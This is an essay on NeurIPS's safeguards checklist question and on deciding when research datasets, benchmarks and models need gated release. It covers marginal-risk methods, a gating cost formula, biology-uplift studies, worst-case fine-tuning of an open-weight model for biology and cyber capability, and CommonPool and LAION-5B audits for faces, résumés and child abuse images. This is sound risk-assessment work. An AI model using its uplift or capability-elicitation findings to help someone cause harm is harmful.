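# Safeguards for releasing research benchmarks, datasets and derived models: when access should be gated and when it need not be

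## What the safeguards question asks of a research release

AI researchers often release test questions, datasets or trained models with their papers for other people to download and use. Nearly all of these releases help other scientists check and extend the work, but a few could also help someone commit fraud, make abusive images or break into computers. Researchers may want to control who gets this riskier material, or change it before release. These measures are called safeguards. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main machine learning conferences) asks about them in question 11 of a checklist that every submitted paper must contain. This question, the safeguards item, requires authors to put their release decision in writing. Releasing dangerous material without safeguards can hurt people, while restricting harmless material wastes other researchers'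 time and makes the results harder to check.

### What researchers release and how they can protect it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to measure what AI systems can do. A dataset is any collection of examples for training or testing a model, and it matters how its makers got the examples. Software collects the examples in a scraped dataset from the internet, usually in such quantity that nobody can inspect each one. A curated dataset is one in which people write, choose or check every item.

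A trained model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Many research groups start from an open-weight model, called the base model, and publish a derived model that modifies or extends it. They may fine-tune the base model, or train it further on a smaller body of data, and release the complete new weights. Or they may release only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the base model's behaviour and does nothing without it. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Other small components also depend on a base model. For example, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, comes with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that pick out recognisable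 features in another model's internal activity. Anyone who wants to use them must first get the robot models' weights elsewhere.

Researchers can gate a release, so that users can download it only after identifying themselves, accepting terms or getting approval. Credentialed access is a form of gating in which anyone who completes a standing procedure, such as a training course plus a signed agreement, gets access. Usage terms are conditions in a licence or agreement on what people may do with the release. Filtering means removing harmful, illegal or private items from a dataset before release, or blocking a model's harmful outputs. Researchers can also hold back part of a release, for instance by publishing a benchmark's method and results without its most dangerous questions.

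### Question 11, clause by clause

NeurIPS (2026) includes the safeguards question in its required paper template. The question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A Yes means that the paper describes safeguards, but does not certify that they work. Authors who answer Yes should point to the section containing the description.

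Misuse risk is how likely people are to use a release to do deliberate harm, and how much harm they could do. NeurIPS sets no threshold for "high". It also does not say whether authors should count all the harm a release could contribute to, or only the marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and information. It seems more sensible to treat the three examples as kinds of release where authors should check the risk than as releases that are always high-risk. Taken literally, the examples would make every language model high-risk, even a tiny one that a student trained on children's stories. NeurIPS can hardly intend that, since it adds a few lines later that "many papers do not require this". Benchmarks and adapters are not among the examples, but a benchmark is data and an adapter is part of a model, so the question covers both if the risk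 is high.

Under question 11, N/A means that "the paper poses no such risks", although the general NeurIPS instructions let it stand more broadly for "not applicable" or for information that is not available. Authors therefore cannot use it here to report that they never looked into misuse. Answering N/A to question 11 is a judgement about risk, whereas under question 13, on the documentation of new assets, it only states that the paper releases nothing new. Authors releasing a large benchmark of school arithmetic can answer Yes to question 13 and still answer N/A to question 11. The word "such" also seems to refer back to *high* risk, so authors need not prove that misuse is impossible. The easiest cases are papers like *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), where the answer is N/A because the only release is analysis code.

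NeurIPS does not define a No answer to this question. By elimination, it should mean that the release carries a high risk and the paper describes no safeguards, but authors also use it more loosely. For example, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) answers No on the grounds that a public model has no usage restrictions or filters.

The guidance below the question is firmer than the question itself. Models with a high risk "for misuse or dual-use" should be released with the safeguards necessary for controlled use. Dual-use work has both legitimate and harmful uses, as most general tools do, so here too the guidance depends heavily on how authors interpret "high". NeurIPS gives mandatory usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as examples, but authors may choose other safeguards. Under question 10, on broader impacts, NeurIPS also mentions monitoring for misuse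 and publishing defences alongside attacks.

There is much less guidance on data. NeurIPS says that scraped datasets "could pose safety risks" and that authors should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. It does not define "unsafe", and it leaves out text, audio and personal information, although scraped forum posts can also do harm. NeurIPS's older *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) fill some of this gap. Their prompts for reviewers include how authors filter offensive content, such as racist language and violent imagery, and whether they have restricted how people may use a dataset. The same guidelines call for more controlled distribution of sensitive or biometric data. An author with scraped text would do well to describe how the team searched for harmful items and what it removed. There is no specific guidance on curated data, even though a few hundred hand-written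 questions about making weapons could be far riskier than a million scraped photographs of birds.

### What a "best faith effort" demands

The last guideline sets the standard for the others. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers need none, but it encourages authors to take the matter into account and "make a best faith effort". The phrase "best faith effort" looks like a blend of "best effort" and "good faith", which both concern how people act more than what they achieve. It is not an established legal or technical term.

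On this reading, authors have to consider honestly whether someone could misuse the release. If the risk is high, they have to try a measure that could realistically reduce it and describe what they did. They do not have to show that the measure would stop every determined person, so a reviewer who objects to a gated dataset merely because an approved user might leak a copy is asking for more than NeurIPS does. Reviewers can fairly object, however, if the makers of an image generator never considered whether it could be used to create abusive images.

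NeurIPS leaves the rest to judgement, namely how high the risk is, which measure suits it, and how much work is proportionate for two doctoral students compared with a company laboratory. The phrase "should be released with necessary safeguards" is in some tension with a sentence that only encourages effort. The two are consistent if the first determines when authors should provide safeguards and the second determines how good those safeguards have to be. NeurIPS does not state this explicitly, however, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same release.

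### A narrower version on the web

The question on the conference website is worded differently from the one in the template. In its web guidelines as of 13 April 2026, NeurIPS asks whether authors have safeguards in place for "models with a high risk for misuse", and gives pretrained language models as the only example. The question does not mention data, although the sentence about scraped datasets and unsafe images still appears below it. The web version also omits safety filters from the suggested measures and leaves out the definition of N/A. It makes the written justification optional, whereas authors using the template are asked for one or two sentences even if they answer N/A.

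The template should take precedence over the web page. Authors fill in the template, reviewers see it, and NeurIPS publishes the final answers with the paper. Authors may not change its questions. A researcher with a risky dataset who reads only the web page could wrongly conclude that question 11 does not apply.

### Where the question comes from

The NeurIPS paper checklist existed before its safeguards item was added. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained that they were building on two earlier experiments, a 2019 reproducibility checklist and the 2020 broader impact statements. Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs wanted them to think about the limitations and possible harms of their work and "hopefully address, but at least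 document" them, with little extra labour.

The NeurIPS (2022) checklist, like the previous year's, had no question about safeguards. It mentioned gated release only as one possible remedy under societal impacts. It did include a question on whether a dataset contained personally identifiable information or offensive content, and on how the authors had checked, for example with a script or by hand on a sample. The 2026 template has no such question, which makes its single sentence on unsafe images seem even less adequate.

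The change probably came in 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) reported in April of that year that the conference had adopted a code that would also inform the checklist. Under the Code's heading "Responsible release and publication strategy", models with a high risk for misuse or dual-use should have safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. The guidance under question 11 repeats this passage almost word for word. Like the web version of the question, the passage covers only models.

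In 2023 authors also entered their checklist answers in OpenReview, the conference's online reviewing system, as the submission instructions told them to (NeurIPS, 2023). That may be why the web guidelines still read like prompts on a form. The broader question was in the template by 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), which tested an AI tool that commented on authors' answers, reprints a version of question 11 that includes data, image generators and scraped datasets.

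In neighbouring passages of the Code, NeurIPS asks for licences that set out the intended use and limitations of data and models, and for stronger protection of sensitive data such as medical records. It also asks researchers to make accessible what others need to understand a release, including code and weights, so that outsiders can scrutinise and audit it. Under the Code, restrictions therefore need a reason. NeurIPS (2026) goes further for datasets and accepts credentialed access only as an exceptional measure.

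### What happens after a No

NeurIPS states in the checklist template that answering No or N/A is generally not a ground for rejection, and calls No "perfectly acceptable" if the authors justify it properly. It warns that reviewers will not take a No well on the questions about a paper's main claims and reproducibility, but gives no such warning for Question 11. In its handbook for the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers of the general rule and asks them to reward authors who are open about possible harms. However, the conference rejects without review any paper that omits the checklist.

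The rule protects the answer, but not necessarily the conduct behind it. Question 9 asks whether the research conforms to the Code of Ethics in every respect. Researchers who release a high-risk model without safeguards can honestly answer No to question 11, but they can hardly answer Yes to question 9, and if they answer No there, they must explain what special circumstances justify the deviation. Reviewers can flag a paper for possible violations of the Code. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs may reject it regardless of its scientific quality.

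NeurIPS seldom rejects papers on ethical grounds. In 2022, reviewers flagged 474 papers for ethics review, and the conference rejected only 2 of its 10,858 submissions on those grounds (NeurIPS, 2023). In practice, having to publish their answer to the safeguards question under their own names puts much more pressure on authors than the risk of rejection does.

### The same release at ACL and ICML

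What other conferences ask depends partly on when they borrowed from NeurIPS. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. It has no separate question on release safeguards, only one on potential risks, where gated release appears among the remedies that authors might discuss. Its data requirements are stricter than those of NeurIPS. Authors report how they checked for offensive content and for information that identifies individuals, and what they did to anonymise it. They also state the intended use of a new dataset or model, and whether that use is compatible with the conditions under which they obtained the original material. Here too a negative answer is not a ground for rejection, but ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions without review if they systematically lack both justifications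 and pointers to the relevant sections.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted the 2022 NeurIPS checklist for its paper guidelines, so ICML (2024) asked about licences, personal information and offensive content, but not about safeguards. ICML's current guidance, *Research Ethics*, is adapted from the NeurIPS Code and still contains no question on release. Authors must make a "reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, and ICML strongly encourages them to propose remedies where feasible. NeurIPS instead expects authors to put that effort into providing safeguards.

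ICML adds that authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative misuse of general-purpose methods. NeurIPS sets a similar limit in question 10, based on whether there is a direct path from the work to the harm. For example, researchers who improve an image generator may reasonably mention that people could use it to make deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos of real people). They need not mention this risk for a generic method of optimising neural networks, even though the method might help someone train a deepfake model faster.

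## How to judge whether a release adds misuse risk

Question 11 leaves authors to decide whether a release carries a "high" risk for misuse. They can settle most cases by asking who could use the release to do what harm, and how much harder that would be without it. A benchmark of school arithmetic takes a minute to judge, because nobody can name a harmful act it would help with. Harder cases call for an estimate, usually a rough one.

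### Name the concern

"Risk" can refer to several different problems with a release, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. Misuse involves someone who intends harm, but privacy harm can occur without intent, as when a well-meaning student recognises a neighbour in a hospital dataset. To protect privacy, authors can remove identifying details or, if the research needs them, limit access to users who sign an agreement. Illegal content, such as sexual images of children in a scraped collection, must be removed entirely, because gating only changes who receives it. Copyrighted material requires permission or a legal exception, though authors can sometimes publish links to the works instead of copies.

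The fifth problem is contamination, which happens when test questions leak into the data that companies train models on. Models can then score well from memory, and the benchmark stops measuring anything useful. Leaks help human test-takers too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) stopped collecting data early on one public benchmark after a few participants found its questions online. To prevent contamination, authors can keep some answers private or put the files behind a form that web crawlers cannot fill in, though such a form would do little to stop a fraudster. Authors who gate a mathematics benchmark for this reason can still answer N/A to question 11, because the gate is meant to keep scores valid, not to prevent misuse.

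### Name the misuser, the act and the step

To assess misuse risk, authors need to identify who might misuse the release, what harm they might do and which step the release would make easier. Suppose a team wants to publish 5,000 fraudulent emails, written by a language model, so that others can train spam filters. The team could consider whether the dataset would make it easier for a small-time fraudster without technical skills to write a convincing message and trick people out of their bank passwords. Saying only that "criminals might use them" is too vague to assess.

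Releasing a dataset of scam messages seems to add little misuse risk, because fraudsters can already get fluent text from a chatbot or copy it from their own spam folders. The harder steps for them are getting past spam filters and collecting the money without attracting the police. If the team also released a tool that predicted which messages would evade the filters, the risk could be greater, because the tool would help with one of those harder steps.

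Misuse risk depends as much on the misuser's skill as on the act. A novice may gain most from a clear explanation, while an expert who does not need one may gain from a tool that saves weeks of work. AI companies often do not specify the misuser's skill level in their safety policies, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), and may underestimate the risk by testing models without considering expert attackers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Authors should list them before release, since they cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason every precaution before release matters more for open weights.

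### Compare with what people can already do

The standard method for this comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. To assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, they compared these with closed models and older technology, such as web search. Their framework adapts threat modelling, a technique from computer security, and has six steps:

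1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry out the misuse, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Email fraud, for instance, is much older than language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing images of child abuse).
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, whereas one that produces more abusive images than the police can investigate adds a lot.
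5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, including with new defences that use the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to two threats and reached opposite verdicts. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers have long had tools for this, defenders can run the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. These images also predate open models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But an open image generator tuned to a particular person's likeness lets people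 without any skill make them on a laptop or a phone. There were already real victims, and defending against the threat seemed hard. Open models cannot be withdrawn after release in either case, so openness alone did not decide the verdicts.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024 and needs to be reassessed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. This was a defensive use of a closed model, but it casts doubt on the earlier assumption about what models can add.

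Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It recommends the most intensive scrutiny for releases that go beyond the best closed models. By that standard, a doctoral student's adapter would normally need very little scrutiny.

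The framework's creators acknowledge that it cannot assess threats nobody has thought of and does not weigh risk against the benefits of openness. Authors who find a considerable marginal risk therefore still have to decide whether reducing it justifies restricting access.

### Which baseline?

Critics have mostly attacked the choice of baseline. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group, considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than total risk. But its *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including unaided human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year and a company's own previous model. The choice can heavily affect the answer. For example, a model that coaches fraudsters might add a lot to what they could do in 2020 but nothing to what they could do last month. *Distinguishing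 Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that AI developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

If everyone measures added risk against last month's baseline, small increases can add up unnoticed. Suppose that 1% of fraud attempts succeed and that each of twenty releases adds a tenth of a percentage point. Every author accurately reports a small increase, yet the success rate triples to 3%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning for open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

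GovAI reports that some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that every company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

The 2025 safety report recommends setting a tolerable level of risk in advance and checking each addition against it. That is reasonable advice for a regulator or a large company, but two researchers with a dataset cannot set a limit for society. They can report how the release changes risk compared with today's tools and compared with the situation before modern AI. Today's tools seem the right baseline for deciding whether to gate access, since withholding a duplicate does not remove the original. The comparison with the situation before modern AI is more useful to conferences and governments, which can see many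 releases at once.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a harsher objection about catastrophes, calling the concept an excuse to go on building dangerous AI systems. Its example is a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' carelessness would not excuse this one, and neither would a correct calculation of marginal risk. If an equally careless laboratory operates next door, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1.99%, and closing the first laboratory reduces it to 1%. The first laboratory's marginal risk is still 0.99 percentage points, because the two are separate sources of danger. Duplicate datasets are different, since a fraudster with one copy gains almost nothing from another.

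Marginal risk is a misleading measure when the total risk is already very high. In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter supposes that there are three AI developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. A disaster is then 99.2% likely with all three and 96% likely with any two. Each developer could therefore claim to add only about three percentage points. An absolute limit works better in such cases. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, which allows failures that prevent safe flight at most once in a billion flight hours. Very few research releases are anywhere near this dangerous, but a detailed set of questions about making pathogens might be.

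### A formula for the decision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. On that basis *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI systems, treats AI risk as expected harm. Authors can apply the same idea to a release:

added harm = N × (p1 − p0) × H

N is the number of people who attempt the misuse, p0 is each person's chance of success without the release, p1 is the chance with it, and H is the harm per success. If a gate stops a share e of these people from getting the release, it is worth its cost C when

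e × N × (p1 − p0) × H > C

Gating access takes up the authors' time and the time of legitimate users who apply, and some people abandon their research because applying is too much trouble.

The added risk is the difference between the two chances, not their ratio. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a release that triples a negligible chance may still do very little harm.

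The numbers in these two cases are invented:

| | Small addition | Large addition |
|---|---|---|
| People attempting misuse (N) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance without the release (p0) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Chance with the release (p1) | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| Added successes | 0.1 | 4 |
| Share the gate stops (e) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Successes prevented | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Gate is worthwhile if it costs less than | 0.03 × H | 1.2 × H |

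Suppose also that each success does $100,000 of harm, and that the gate takes an hour from each of 500 legitimate users, whose time is worth $40 an hour. The gate then costs $20,000. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm in the first case and $120,000 in the second, so it is worth using only for the second release. With the gate, 2.8 of the second release's four added successes still happen.

Authors who cannot estimate p1 can instead calculate how much the release would have to raise each misuser's chance of success to justify the gate. With these figures, the threshold is about 0.67 percentage points. A reviewer can then ask whether an increase of that size is plausible, which is easier to argue about than whether the risk is "high".

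The formula holds N constant, but an easy tool may attract people who would never have tried without it. In that case, the added harm is H times the increase in successes due to the release. The formula also assumes that the people the gate stops are typical misusers. A gate probably stops casual misusers more often than determined ones, and if the casual ones would mostly have failed anyway, the formula overstates the gate's benefit.

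### Delay, and who benefits from it

A gate may only postpone misuse until people find a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this for AI models that both attackers and defenders can use. Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. The capability that an immediate release adds for a group, measured t years later, is then

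q × exp(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The faster a group can find a substitute, the less the release adds.

In one of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, but skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, the release has added about 0.82 units of capability for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders. If attackers instead find substitutes faster than defenders, restriction mainly delays the defenders. Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of an open release, and a gate can be useful against them even if professionals get around it.

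Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of assumptions tested. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed that range and rose to 32.3% when he widened it. The model is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for choosing a policy.

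Landolt and colleagues make a stronger case for giving defenders access first. In their model, an attacker races to exploit software flaws while a defender races to patch them, and an AI laboratory decides when each side gets its newest system. Giving both sides better AI at the same time barely helped the defender and raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving the defender a head start lowered it to 0.26. The researchers then varied their estimates of AI capabilities, using 150 random draws for each of four steps from one AI system to the next. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

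The estimates came from five simulated experts, all the same language model playing different roles. The draws reflect how far these five disagreed and would not reveal an error they shared. A head start also helps only if defenders act in time. In another of Commey's examples, they have only an 11% chance of deploying their protection in time, despite a full year's notice. Giving defenders a head start makes most sense for releases such as a collection of working attacks on current software, where researchers can warn the people who maintain it, but most datasets have no such defenders.

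### What two studies could measure

All of this depends on numbers that authors often do not have. They can begin to estimate them for common crimes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without AI from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, then works out how much AI adds. But rare attacks leave few records, and the harm from one could range from nothing to thousands of deaths. Even p1 − p0 can be very uncertain. If p0 is between 0.5% and 2%, and p1 is between 1% and 3%, the release might add anywhere from nothing to 2.5 percentage points.

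Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such cases. Commenting on draft NIST guidance in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues likewise advise against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing risk estimates with a risk threshold. They would also allow thresholds for a model's capabilities, which people can at least test.

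OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a technically skilled attacker with perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. They made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with three open-weight models that were already available (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

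In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On a set of outside tests, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and no model succeeded on simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities without substantially advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

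The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not modify the rival models in the same way. But a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. The study therefore offers evidence on whether p1 exceeds p0, but not on N or H. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach a dangerous level, so they recommend considering absolute risk too.

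Results like these also go out of date quickly. By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, as Landolt and colleagues note.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much language models helped biology novices solve problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one of the two conditions. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with language models. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The difference of about 12 percentage points is more relevant to the formula.

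On a test of practical virology problems, novices with language models scored 0.277 on average, compared with 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts without them. The models did not help on one long virology task, perhaps because every participant received the key scientific paper. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit. The models' safeguards did not seem to hinder novices much, since 89.6% of those using the models gave no sign of difficulty. However, participants knew which condition they were in, and the study included only tasks on a computer.

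*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found a different result when novices tried to carry out the core steps of producing a virus in a laboratory. Only 4 of the 77 with language models succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. The models may have helped with one step, growing cells, where 80% of those who stayed for the full study succeeded with them and 63% without. With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Still, the contrast with the computer tasks is a good reason not to estimate p1 − p0 from test scores alone, because a novice who can answer questions about a procedure may be unable to carry it out.

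## Scraped and curated datasets: what can be checked before release

Authors can judge the misuse risk of a dataset only if they know what is in it. They know what a curated dataset contains, but usually can't know this for a large scraped one. A person viewing one image per second without a break would need almost 160 years to look through five billion images. Authors therefore have to rely on software, and a filter that misses a fixed share of the bad items lets more of them through as the dataset grows. Scraping also collects people's data without their consent. Someone who posts a résumé online to find a job, for example, has not agreed to its use in training an image generator.

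These are good reasons for NeurIPS to single out scraped data, though what the data are about matters at least as much as how they were collected. *COSMIO* (2026), a benchmark built from astronomical observations, answers N/A to question 11 because its data contain no human subjects, private data or scraped personal content. That answer is sound even if nobody has inspected every measurement, because measurements of galaxies don't reveal private information about people.

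### CommonPool and the faces that blurring missed

DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that a research team released in April 2023 for training models that connect images with text. The team took the image addresses from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web, downloaded the images and discarded those that automatic filters flagged as sexual or toxic. It also ran a face detector on the rest, so the download script blurs detected faces by default.

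*DataComp* (2023) reports a test of this detector on 3,293 images. The detector found a face in 90.53% of the images that contained one (its recall). Its precision was 75.87%, so about a quarter of the images it flagged had no real face. The team was right to care more about recall, since blurring an occasional cartoon doesn't harm anyone's privacy. But at this recall, the detector misses about 950 of every 10,000 images with faces. A patient person could find most of those by hand in a small collection, but CommonPool is too large for that.

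Two years later, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, estimated how many images contained faces that the first detector had missed. They downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million items, and ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 images from it. Rekognition detected faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854. The others were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up to the full collection, this rate gives about 109 million images (95% confidence interval: 100 to 119 million).

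The true number is probably higher, because Rekognition misses faces too. In the DataComp team's own test, the first detector flagged about 25,000 of the 100,000 images. If its precision was 75.87% and its recall 90.53%, about 19,000 of those flags were correct and it missed about 2,000 other images with faces. At that rate, it would have missed roughly 250 million in all of CommonPool. Most of the confirmed faces were under 400 square pixels, so a stranger would struggle to recognise them. Still, 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 48 showed a child under 13.

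To find résumés, Hong and colleagues used software to read the text inside the images and searched it for terms like "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept only the 168 for whom a LinkedIn profile or news article matched at least three details, such as job title or graduation year. Since the sample was a thousandth of the collection, the estimate for the whole collection is 168,000 résumés, with an interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The researchers' headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval, and it excludes résumés that the keyword search missed and those of people without a public profile.

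Some of the résumés gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or the contact details of referees. Even an applicant willing to make a résumé public could not have consented for the children or referees. The researchers also found passports, driving licences and credit cards with security codes. Blurring faces does not remove these details or the metadata that cameras embed in image files, which CommonPool's download tool extracts and saves. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 images with location tags and found that 28.6% of the tags gave precise coordinates.

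Hong and colleagues object to the common defence that scraped material was already public. They argue that information scattered across the web is hard to find, and that collecting it in one place removes this protection. The law partly supports their objection. European data protection law covers personal data even when anyone can read it online, while California law exempts some public information. The defence seems strong for a press photograph of a head of state but weak for a job seeker's home address.

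### LAION-5B and the limits of matching

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, published by the nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the linked files. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* counted 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had validated 1,008.

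Researchers generally may not search for such images by eye, so Thiel used software to find them, as he explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He started with the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be sexual and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes its fingerprint (a hash) and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that is allowed to view such material, confirmed the matches. Thiel then used numerical descriptions of the images to find others with similar content, which he also ran through PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, flagged possible abuse images that were not yet on any list.

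LAION had tried to filter the links before release, partly with keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen. For instance, people who post abuse images don't label them "underaged", and the word describes a legal status that an image model has hardly learned to recognise. He thought LAION could have excluded every *known* abuse image by consulting a child safety organisation while assembling the dataset.

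LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and reissued it on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. To clean it, LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a shorter list from Thiel. It compared these with hashes it had computed for its own images in 2023, and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them.

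If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with the old list could have compared it with the new one and obtained a directory of abuse images, as Thiel had pointed out to Hendrix. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of links that its classifier and keyword filters judged suspicious, which hid the illegal ones among a much larger set of removed links. It also gated the reissue, so users have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

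LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and thinks most of those links are dead. The original dataset may have contained more abuse images, because lists of known images omit new ones and LAION matched exact hashes, which change completely if somebody crops or recompresses a picture. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the real total was two to five times what he had found, partly because about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough for data on this scale, and recommends obtaining hash lists from expert organisations.

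Thiel could do his study only because LAION had published its list, so his findings are not a reason for researchers to keep scraped datasets secret. Companies that never publish their datasets collect from the same web. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that in 2025 it had flagged 1,098,047 possible abuse images while scanning public web data for AI training. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them, and the other 99.6% were false alarms.

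Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold for a match. A loose threshold makes sense for deciding what to delete, because losing a million harmless images out of billions barely affects a model. But Amazon also sent the unreviewed matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting line, with so little detail that its staff could not act on them. Reports need a much stricter standard than deletions, and should include where the image was found and how it was matched.

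### NudeNet

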